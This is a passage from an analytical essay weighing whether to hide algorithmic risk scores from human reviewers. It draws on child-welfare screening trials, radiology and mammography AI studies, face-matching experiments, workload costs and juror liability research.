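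There are several reasons to treat the 29% with caution. It comes from the 3,431 children whose first report was in the trial's first year. Grimon and Mills chose this group after the trial began and had not registered the choice in advance, though it was sensible, because children first reported later had little time to appear in the hospital records before every team got access to the scores. When they included all 4,681 children, the effect on an index combining the five measures was about a fifth smaller, and its margin of error just included zero.

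Much of the benefit may also come from a few children. The share in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.6% to about 0.5%, which Grimon and Mills put at about 20 fewer children. Software errors also disrupted the random assignment, so the researchers dropped 238 children. In the first-year group, the errors let teams see the scores of 61 children that should have been hidden. If those 61 children would otherwise have had no relevant hospital visits, the effect on the index would shrink by about a quarter and could be due to chance.

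Children with a previous hospital record were slightly less likely to be in the group with scores, which might have made that group look healthier. But adjusting for this and other differences hardly changed the result. The trial is good evidence that the score helped, though it is only weak evidence of the size of the benefit.

### How a score could help without changing the number of visits

Teams screened in about 30% of children whether or not they saw the score. Seeing it did not make them more likely to screen in children with high scores, so any benefit must have come from choosing different children for other reasons.

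Two findings support this. Screened-out children later did somewhat better on the hospital index if their teams had seen the score, though the margin of error just includes zero. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of screened-in children when teams had the score and 6% when they did not. The first finding is more useful because no investigator visited the screened-out children after that report, so a leaked score could not have influenced an investigation. But better selection could have reduced injuries overall only if the investigations also protected children. Otherwise, it would only have moved injuries from the screened-out group to the screened-in group.

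Grimon and Mills propose that the score spared teams the tedious work of summarising a family's history, so they could think about what the model lacked, especially the new allegation. When the score was available, the teams' notes were more likely to mention siblings or custody (63% compared with 59%) and to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (69% compared with 65%). The score helped most in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

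This explanation is plausible, but the notes support it only weakly. The researchers chose the word groups after broader searches of the text had found no pattern. The words about time also include "past" and "history", which may refer to the same information the model already used. Teams also did not spend measurably less time on each case.

Grimon and Mills also cannot tell whether the score itself mattered or only the reminder to consider the family's history. If a reminder is enough, an agency could hide the score, show a short summary of the records instead, and keep the benefit.

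Withholding the score may also have made screening less fair. When teams could not see it, they were about 43 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black child with a below-median score than another child with a similarly low score. This gap almost disappeared when the score was shown. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

### Mornings with the score, afternoons without it

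A second study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), suggests that hiding a score may do much less harm. It examined a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar score in December 2021. The county's case-management software could display the score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial.

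The data contain about 130,000 observations, each pairing a child with a report. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score modestly reduced the share of low-risk reports that teams screened in but did not change the share of higher-risk ones, and that its influence declined over time. They also report a shift towards the less intrusive of the county's two investigation tracks.

The evidence for these conclusions is weaker than one would expect from the 130,000 figure. The analyses of the score's availability use about 22,800 observations, and those of its actual use only 6,845. In the availability analysis with the most controls, the score lowered the screen-in rate for the lowest-risk reports by an estimated 3.7 percentage points, plus or minus about 4.5. The same analysis implies a rise of about 5 points for high-risk reports, which does not fit the conclusion that they were unaffected.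 The lowest-risk reports were assigned to the less intrusive track less often when the score was available.

The larger problem is that mornings and afternoons differed in other ways. After the score was introduced, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Doctors, schools and police tend to call at different times of day, so morning and afternoon teams received different kinds of allegation. To separate the score's effect from that of the time of day, the researchers needed to know how mornings and afternoons had differed beforehand. The abstract describes such a comparison, but according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made it impossible.

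The score's influence faded even though teams consulted it more often over time. They may have learned to anticipate it, or begun to look it up as a formality. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, Grimon and Mills found no clear decline when they split the first year's children into three groups by date.

Recordings from another Colorado county help explain why a score might have little influence. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of screening teams in Douglas County discussing 207 reports, some with a score and some without. The workers took notice of very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score clashed with their own view, they often explained that the model gave too much weight to the past or lacked context. The researchers found only two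 cases in which a high score changed a decision.

These transcripts come from soon after the score was introduced, when workers were still getting used to it. They are consistent with the Colorado trial, because a score can change what a team discusses without anyone deferring to it, but they make it less plausible that the score had a very large effect.

### When the displayed score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County made it possible to measure how far screeners followed the score. After the tool was introduced, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports made between 2015 and 2017, both before and after the tool's introduction. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

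Screeners' decisions followed the recalculated score more closely than the displayed one. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners referred almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these choices, as more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

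Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated overstated scores much like correct ones. At the top, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which only a supervisor could override. Screeners and supervisors screened in 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they recognised false flags somewhat better than chance but still sent investigators to most of those families. A later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, found a slight automation bias when screening out needed a supervisor's approval.

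This is almost the reverse of the experiment with NHS mammogram readers, who missed many more cancers when the program did not mark them. The most likely reason is that Allegheny's screeners also had the details of the call and could open the original records, which still held the information that the model had lost. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Screeners who start their careers with the score may find its mistakes harder to spot.

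The test was also easy in some respects. The recalculated score corrects the model's inputs but may still be wrong about the child. Screeners who read the records would have moved towards it even without seeing the displayed score. A score that is wrong because the records are misleading would be much harder to catch. The screening decision may also have changed some recalculated scores, since records can change as a case develops, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think this had little effect.

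The screen-in rate for the highest-risk reports jumped in the month the score was introduced, so screeners were not simply ignoring it. The glitch therefore shows that people can use a score and still resist some of its errors, provided they have time to examine the evidence behind it.

### The cost of withholding and the question of order

Taken at face value, the Colorado trial implies that hiding the score from screeners leads to about 6 more injury visits per 100 reported children, with a plausible range of 1 to 11 before allowing for the problems with the sample. The morning-and-afternoon study gives no reason to expect an increase near the top of that range, but its design is too weak to rule one out. An agency should therefore have evidence of a benefit large enough to justify the risk before withholding a similar score from screeners.

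The case for hiding the score is stronger for investigators than for screeners, though it rests on reasoning rather than a trial. Screeners often have minutes and a second-hand account, whereas investigators can spend weeks on a case and see the home. Investigators therefore need a summary of old records less, and their independent findings are more valuable because they can show where the score was wrong.

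None of these studies compared different orders of display. In the Colorado trial, teams heard the allegation before they looked up the score, but they did not record a decision in between. So nobody can say how often the score changed a team's mind, or whether teams would have used it better if they had recorded a decision first.

A small change to the trial's routine would be enough to test this. Half of the teams could vote after hearing the allegation and reviewing the records, then look up the score and vote again, while the others continued as before. Injuries severe enough for hospital care are too rare to compare the two orders quickly, but within months the changed votes would show for which families the score had altered the team's decision, and in which direction. If the proposed mechanism is right, voting first might do harm, because the team would finish most of its discussion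 before the score could help it focus on the new allegation.

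## When hiding the score lowers accuracy

In the Colorado trial, children seem to have done better when screening teams could see the score, which counts against hiding it. A visible score can mislead reviewers, but hiding it also removes any useful information it contains. Whether hiding the score improves accuracy depends on how accurate the model is and how well reviewers can tell when the score is wrong.

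### The break-even point

Suppose a reviewer answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and is right 80% of the time. A model is right 90% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. Out of 100 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 72 | 8 |
| Reviewer wrong | 18 | 2 |

Seeing the score can only help or harm in the 26 cases where the two disagree. Let f be the share of these disagreements in which the reviewer adopts the model's answer. If the reviewer cannot tell good advice from bad, f is the same for both kinds, so the reviewer corrects 18f mistakes and makes 8f new ones:

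accuracy = 80% + 18%·f − 8%·f = 80% + 10%·f

A reviewer who defers to the score half the time is right 85% of the time, and one who always defers is right 90%. Hiding the score lowers this reviewer's accuracy unless the reviewer would have ignored it.

If the model is right only 70% of the time, the model alone is right in 14 cases and the reviewer alone is right in 24. Accuracy is then 80% − 10%·f, so hiding the score is the better policy. Neither result changes if the reviewer and the model make more of the same mistakes, because both kinds of disagreement fall by the same number of cases and the difference between them stays at 10.

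For a reviewer with no sense of when the model is wrong, the question is therefore simply whether the model is more accurate than the reviewer. Most reviewers probably have some such sense. Let a be the share of correct advice that the reviewer adopts when the two disagree, and w the share of wrong advice. With the better model:

accuracy = 80% + 18%·a − 8%·w

A reviewer who adopts 90% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice is right 93% of the time, more often than either the reviewer or the model alone. With the weaker model, the same adoption rates would raise the reviewer's accuracy to 83%, even though that model is less accurate than the reviewer. The weaker model is worth showing only if the reviewer adopts its correct advice at least 1.7 times as often as its wrong advice (24 divided by 14).

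*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the terms "relative AI-reliance" for *a* and "relative self-reliance" for 1 − *w*, the share of wrong advice that people resist. A period of hide-then-reveal would supply the first opinions needed to measure both, and these measures would show whether the score helps. The revision rate alone would not show this, because it doesn't separate good advice from bad.

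### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better model

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether professionals get the benefit this arithmetic implies. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

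The researchers randomly varied two kinds of information. Some readings came with predictions from CheXpert, a program trained on about 220,000 X-rays, which used only the image. Some came with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 68 read the same patients both with and without the predictions, so the researchers could see how each radiologist's estimates changed.

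Most conditions in the chest have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists set the standard. A condition counted as present if their average estimate of its probability was above 50%. This measures agreement with experts rather than with the truth, and it may underrate the program if the specialists tended to make the same mistakes as the radiologists. The main results did not change under several other definitions of the standard.

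The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When they could see its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the program's shrank by about 18%, but on average they came no closer to the specialists' answers. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions improved accuracy when the program was confident that a condition was absent and lowered it when the program was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident, and usually right, that a condition was absent.

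### Two mistakes in using the prediction

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the program's prediction with their own view. The calculation uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the program's evidence is how many times likelier its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent:

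log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the program's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

For someone who weighs both sources correctly, b (the weight on the program's evidence) and d (the weight on their own assessment) both equal 1. In the version that best fits the data, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88, so the radiologists gave the program far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the program supplies independent evidence that should quadruple those odds. The right answer is 50%, but a radiologist with these weights would estimate about 30%.

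Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person whose only mistake is giving the program's predictions too little weight still gains from seeing them, because each estimate moves in the right direction, though not far enough. This mistake alone is therefore not a reason to hide the predictions.

The harm comes from the correlation neglect described earlier, because the radiologists overlooked that the program's prediction and their own reading came from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has noticed a shadow on the X-ray puts the chance at 70%. The program predicts 40%. Because this is higher than 10%, the radiologist takes it as further evidence for the condition and becomes more confident. But if the program normally gives 80% when such a shadow is due to the condition, 40% suggests that the shadow has another cause, and the radiologist should have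 become less confident.

The researchers estimate that this mistake would point radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, their average error rose by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell by about 0.10 in the quarter of readings where the prediction should clearly have helped, and rose by 0.03 in the rest, where the radiologists moved the right way but could easily go too far. Across all readings, these changes almost exactly cancel out.

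The account of the two mistakes depends on a statistical model, so it is less certain than the finding of no average gain. But it explains why uncertain predictions made the radiologists less accurate, which underweighting cannot. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a more accurate program would make fewer uncertain predictions.

### What hundreds of other experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, although many people cite the paper for the claim that people and AI do badly together. People with AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone.

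The second figure matters more for blinding, because fully withholding the score leaves the person working alone, and people usually did better with the AI than without it. The shortfall of 0.23 is mostly relevant to whether to keep the person in the decision at all. It may also be slightly overstated, because the better of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. They classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with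 the AI, and in this task they were sometimes also told how accurate the AI was on that type of image.

The break-even formula fits both results. The hotel figures match what we would expect if people adopted the AI's answer in 78% of disagreements and could not tell when it was wrong. In the bird task, people must have been able to tell when to trust the AI, as Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest, because indiscriminate trust in an AI less accurate than they were would have lowered their accuracy below 81%.

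The team's newer analysis covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and shows much the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, read and code 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, people or AI. The second estimate comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI by itself, and the gap drops to 0.20 without the outliers. The checks on the agents' work were also small. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to older software.

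### Face matching with a very accurate system

Face-matching experiments show especially clearly the gap in accuracy between an aided person and a good system. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) asked members of the public whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84, in most cases with a system's answer on the screen. The researchers told them how accurate the system was and asked them to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

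Participants' accuracy rose from 75% to 83% when they saw answers from a system that was right 97.6% of the time, so hiding the answers would have lowered their accuracy by eight percentage points. Even with the answers, they made about seven times as many errors as the system alone. By the break-even formula, they would also have scored 83% if they had accepted the system's answer in only about a third of disagreements, chosen at random. Adding a similarity score to each answer made no significant difference.

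Carragher and Hancock expected people to do better when the system's mistakes were obvious. In their last experiment, one version of the system was wrong on eight pairs that people working alone almost always got right, and correct on the other 76. Someone who accepted its answers on those 76 and judged the eight as well as people working alone would have scored more than 99%. Participants scored 83%, below the system's 90.5%. They overruled many of its correct answers and accepted some of its obvious mistakes.

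Participants who saw answers from a system that was right just 55% of the time did about as well as before, even when the researchers had told them only that it would be right on "most" pairs. This suggests that people can roughly judge how good a system is overall, though they are bad at judging its individual answers.

The participants were laypeople who received £2.50 each, and border officers with years of practice might do better. Carragher and Hancock also had to invent the system's errors, because the real system behind the experiments classified every pair correctly.

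Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used a program's real mistakes instead. The program was right on about 93% of pairs, and across three experiments the groups who saw its answers did not outperform it. In the first experiment, between 30 and 40 of the 94 participants beat the program in each condition where they could see its answers, but 30 also beat it when they could not. Most of those successes therefore probably came from skill with faces or luck, rather than from using the program well.

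### Using the model without showing it to the reviewer

Hiding a score from reviewers lowers accuracy most when the organisation makes no other use of the score. The organisation can avoid much of this loss by using the model alone to decide some cases, or by combining the score with the reviewer's judgement after the reviewer has finished.

*Delegation* means giving each case to whoever is likely to do better on it. Suppose the 90% model is confident on three quarters of cases, where it is right 98% of the time, and unsure on the rest, where it is right 66% of the time. The model decides the confident cases alone, and the reviewer, still right 80% of the time, decides the others without seeing the score. Overall accuracy is then 93.5%, slightly higher than that of the discerning reviewer who sees every score, and the reviewer reads only a quarter of the cases.

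Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out the best policy of this kind. For each X-ray, the program's prediction determined whether the decision went to the program, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and that a false alarm costs half as much as a missed finding. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the program decides nearly every case under the best policy if a missed finding costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists take part in about half of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction.

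They conclude that radiologists and AI should divide cases between them rather than work on the same ones together. This conclusion depends on the mistakes radiologists make in using the predictions, because if they weighed the predictions correctly, the best policy would show them the predictions in many more cases. Nobody has tested the policy in clinical practice, and radiologists might read differently if they knew that they received only the cases the program was unsure about. A milder form of delegation is already in use in breast screening, as in the Swedish MASAI trial, where software helps to decide whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram.

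In *formula combination*, the reviewer and the model judge every case separately, and a fixed calculation merges their opinions. A yes or no from each is not enough. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, and they give only yes-or-no answers, the best rule for settling disagreements is always to follow the model, so the reviewer adds nothing.

If an organisation knows when a reviewer is sure, it can use the model's score to improve accuracy without showing it to the reviewer, so the score cannot influence them. Suppose the reviewer is sure in half of cases and right in 98% of those, but right in only 62% of the others, for an average of 80%. If the model is right in 90% of the cases where the reviewer is unsure, then following the reviewer when they are sure and the model when they are not gives the right answer 94% of the time.

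In the radiology data, a simple weighted formula of this kind combined the program's prediction with the estimate of a radiologist who had the clinical history but not the prediction. It did better than the program alone, with an area under the curve of 0.88 compared with 0.85. Guo and colleagues use the best possible combination of separate human and AI predictions as their benchmark for what a team could achieve. The experiments above suggest that people rarely reach this benchmark when they combine the predictions themselves.

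Someone has to set a formula's weights using cases with known answers, and the weights go out of date when the model changes. Reviewers who know that a formula will adjust their estimates may exaggerate them. A formula also cannot detect an upside-down photograph or a file that belongs to another patient. Carragher and Hancock, who suggest this approach for face matching, add that the human operator would still need a way to flag the system's worst errors.

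### Explanations and training

Many designers would rather keep showing the score and teach people to use it better. Explanations are the most popular method, but the evidence for them is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that came with explanations, but the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

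An explanation can also persuade people of a wrong answer. In one study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, while adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. In a comparison on the same kind of task, people who saw explanations written by a language model recovered least often from the model's mistakes, and those who saw plain probabilities recovered most often. These differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason to test an explanation on cases where the model is wrong before adopting it.

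Brief training does not seem to be enough. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists written instructions, a video and 50 example X-rays with the program's output, and required them to pass a comprehension test before starting. The radiologists still gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap. Some were also offered a bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference.

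Months of practice with feedback on each person's own cases might work better. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the predictions. If that link is causal, training should teach people about their own mistakes as well as the model's.

### How the balance moves as models improve

The break-even formula also shows what happens as models improve. The table is for a hypothetical reviewer who is 80% accurate alone and adopts 90% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice, however accurate the model is.

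| Model alone | Reviewer with the score | Lost by hiding it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83% | 3 |
| 90% | 93% | 13 |
| 95% | 95.5% | 15.5 |
| 99% | 97.5% | 17.5 |

As the model improves, hiding its score lowers accuracy by a steadily larger amount, while the reviewer contributes less. Once the model is right more than 96% of the time, this reviewer makes the results worse than the model's own answers. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the reviewer disagrees with it on about 206 cases in 1,000 and is right in only 8 of them. To improve on the model, the reviewer would have to reject its wrong advice about 25 times as often as its correct advice.

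Few people seem to be that discerning. Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In medicine, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Using GPT-4 closed only about a tenth of the gap between the physicians and the model. Everett's physicians closed more than half of the gap with a version of GPT-4 set up to work alongside them, so better design can recover much of the accuracy people lose by using a model badly.

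Hiding the score entirely is becoming harder to justify on accuracy grounds, at least where the model is clearly better than the reviewer. Having the reviewer and the model judge each case separately, then combining their results with a good rule, avoids this problem because the model's answer still counts towards the decision. The rule can also give that answer more weight as the model improves.

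### What average accuracy can hide

All these calculations count every error equally, but some errors matter much more than others, and a model's mistakes may be concentrated among those. Suppose a set of 1,000 cases includes 20 unusual ones that the model always gets wrong. Without the score, a reviewer is right on 80% of both the unusual and the ordinary cases. With the score, the reviewer is right on 93% of the ordinary cases but only 40% of the unusual ones.

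Showing the score raises overall accuracy from 80% to 92%, which would look like a large success in a trial, but the reviewer gets 8 of the unusual cases right instead of 16. Showing the score prevents about 127 errors on ordinary cases and causes 8 on unusual ones, so hiding it is better if an error on an unusual case does more than 16 times as much harm as one on an ordinary case. That could well be true if the unusual cases are fast-growing cancers and the errors on ordinary cases lead to unnecessary follow-up scans.

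The experiments show signs of this pattern. The NHS readers in Taib's study found far fewer of the cancers that the program had missed. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the system wrongly answered "same" on two pairs of different people, the kind of mistake that lets an impostor through, and participants' accuracy on those pairs fell by an average of 15 points. Kokje and colleagues also report that people did worse on pairs the program got wrong than overall without its help, although some of those pairs may have been harder for people anyway.

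A shared model can also make the same mistake in many places. Suppose a traveller with someone else's passport has to pass five officers, each with a 20% chance of being fooled. If the officers judge independently, the traveller gets past all five about once in 3,000 attempts. If all five see the same wrong "match" and it raises each officer's chance of being fooled to 60%, the traveller succeeds about once in 13. Measuring each officer's average accuracy would not reveal this, because the danger comes from officers being wrong about the same person.

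Delegation is even more vulnerable to such errors because nobody reviews the cases that the model decides with confidence. In the earlier example, the model is wrong on 2% of those cases, or 15 of every 1,000 cases overall. Blinded audits of a random sample would catch some of these errors, but the sample would have to be large to contain many of them.

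## Time, workload and legal exposure

Hiding a score takes extra working time. A reviewer who sees the score late may have to look at the case again, and two separate readings produce disagreements that somebody has to settle. An organisation that does not use the score at all also loses *triage*, in which the score determines how much human attention a case gets. Losing triage adds by far the most time, but an organisation can avoid this by hiding the score from reviewers while still using it to sort their cases.

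### The cost of a second look

The clearest comparison comes from timing studies of software that looks for small growths in lung scans. *Pricing and cost-saving potential for deep-learning computer-aided lung nodule detection software* pooled the published timings in 2023. Radiologists took an average of 162 seconds per scan without software. They saved 77 seconds when they saw the software's marks from the start, but needed an extra 33 to 41 seconds when they saw the marks only after a full reading. Hiding the marks at first therefore took about 200 seconds per scan, more than twice the 85 seconds needed when they were visible throughout. The figures come from different radiologists using different products, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

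A newer review, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), is less conclusive. It estimates that second-reader use added 78 seconds per scan, with a margin of error from 58 seconds saved to 213 added. Concurrent display saved an estimated 11 seconds, but the margin of error is about eight minutes either way, and the published statistics imply that this estimate rests on just two studies. The review also mixes modern software with much older programs.

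Concurrent display may save time partly because reviewers search less, which is also a likely reason why they miss what the software misses. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a 2023 review, reports that sensitivity was about two percentage points higher with second reading than with concurrent reading. It still calls concurrent reading much more feasible, because radiologists have little time.

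How much time software saves also depends on the task. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, a 2026 study of liver scans, AI cut the median reading time from 38 to 30 seconds when radiologists had to report every lesion. When they had to report only lesions that might be cancer, the time hardly changed, at 17 seconds with AI and 18 without. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 study from Singapore, found savings of about 8 to 20 seconds per mammogram, with the largest among junior residents. Outside image reading, it is less clear how much time reviewers spend by answering before they see the AI's output. Doing so plausibly added a minute to the ten-minute cases in Everett's trial.

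In the German screening programme, second looks add little to the total reading time because they are rarely requested. Eisemann and colleagues measured a median reading time of 30 seconds for examinations with neither a "normal" tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for those with a safety-net alert. Radiologists saw the alert for only 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. At about 70 extra seconds each, that comes to 43 hours, or 0.6 seconds per woman in the group. Even this may overstate the time added by the alerts, since images that trigger one are probably harder to read anyway.

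Revealing the score after every reading would take much more time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, studied Norway's screening programme, where two radiologists read each of about 247,000 examinations a year. Allowing one minute per reading, well above the measured median of 25 seconds, they estimated 6.5 person-years of work. On the same assumptions, a second look of ten seconds per reading would add 1.1 person-years.

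### The cost of settling disagreements

Settling a disagreement takes far longer than reading an image. Hovda and colleagues allow five minutes for each case that goes to a consensus meeting, with an average of 2.5 radiologists present, so each case takes 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time. They allow an hour of one radiologist's time for each woman recalled.

In the English data, blinding the second human reader was associated with about 200 more disagreements and 200 fewer recalls per 100,000 women. At Norwegian rates, settling the disagreements would take about 42 hours, while the avoided recalls would free 200 hours. If blinding caused both changes, it would save time overall.

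When software replaces one of the human readers, the extra arbitration is a larger burden. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this with NHS records. Ordinary human readings fell by 46%, from about 250,000 to 134,000, but arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Judging from the published totals, the researchers counted each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones. On that basis, the additional arbitration offset a fifth of the saving, and total reader time fell by 32%.

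An increase in recalls could cancel the saving. In Norway, replacing one of the two readers would save 3.3 person-years, or about 4.5% of radiologists' work at the country's breast centres. If the recall rate also rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional assessments would take 4.6 person-years.

A badly set threshold can easily produce too many flags. The NHS study also ran the program on 9,266 current cases in London without letting it affect anyone's care. At first, it flagged 11% of women at one screening service and 12% at the other, compared with 4% and 5% for the first human readers. The researchers noticed this after about two weeks and set a stricter threshold. Because they had kept the program out of the decisions, the extra flags created no work for arbitrators. A short period of full withholding is therefore a sensible way to introduce a new model, whichever arrangement the organisation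 plans to use later.

### MASAI and the value of triage

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest evidence for using scores and showing them to reviewers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading without AI. In the AI group, software rated each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas in the images.

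The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (mostly larger than 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |

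The trial's main question was whether AI-supported screening would lead to more interval cancers. Its designers decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result narrowly met this limit. It does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, contrary to the AusDoc headline.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years without AI, and some might never have caused harm.

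*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. The sorting rule alone can explain this reduction. If 90% of examinations have one reader and the rest have two, the average is 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a reduction of 45%.

Extra recalls reduced this benefit only slightly. Among the first 80,033 women, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. On the Norwegian assumptions, 44% fewer readings would free about 2.9 person-years, and the slightly higher recall rate would use up about 0.4 of them.

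MASAI compared ordinary double reading with a system in which the software both sorted the examinations and showed radiologists its findings. No group had the sorting without the display, so the trial does not show what effect blinding the radiologists would have had. The higher sensitivity might come from the software's marks drawing attention to cancers, from radiologists taking more care over examinations rated 10, or from both. The display may also have done some harm that the trial could not detect, for instance by reassuring a single reader about a cancer that the software had rated low.

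Blinding would probably have kept most of the reduction in readings, because a scheduling program can use the rating to assign one or two readers without showing it to them. The readers might be slower without the marks, but AI can still help when they don't see its output. The software also raised detection in ScreenTrustCAD, where radiologists read blinded, a difference from MASAI that Lehnen and colleagues point out.

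A follow-up trial could keep MASAI's sorting rule for everyone and hide the marks from a random half of readers until they had recorded a first opinion. EDITH, the large British trial, will not isolate the effect of hiding the marks, because its groups differ in how many people read each image as well as in what those people see.

Triage can cut human reading by more than it did in Sweden. Yao and Chae discuss a Norwegian study of layered breast X-rays, which used old images to estimate that triage could cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If a programme with two readers per examination cuts reading by more than half, no human reads some of the images, so hiding scores cannot protect independent judgement on them.

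### How jurors see a second reading

A radiologist who misses something that the software caught may have to defend the error in court. In March 2026, *Nature Health* published an experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered such a case. In the scenario, described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a patient suffered permanent brain damage after a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan that the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal.

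In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. About 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two. If the two groups were equal in size, that 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

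In both versions, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm. Jurors seem to have given credit for the extra effort, or for evidence that the radiologist had formed an opinion without the AI. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the radiologist who gave an opinion before seeing the AI's result also looked at the scan one more time. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after the AI flagged it, would have helped to separate them.

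Bernstein, the study's lead author, told AJMC (2026), a medical publication, that practices face a likely trade-off: reading twice takes longer but lowers liability when the radiologist misses something. This gives hospitals a reason to adopt hide-then-reveal even if it doesn't help patients. It also gives radiologists a reason to record a first reading without doing it carefully. A log with two entries might persuade a jury even if the radiologist spent five seconds on the first, though the patient's lawyer could discover this by asking for the times.

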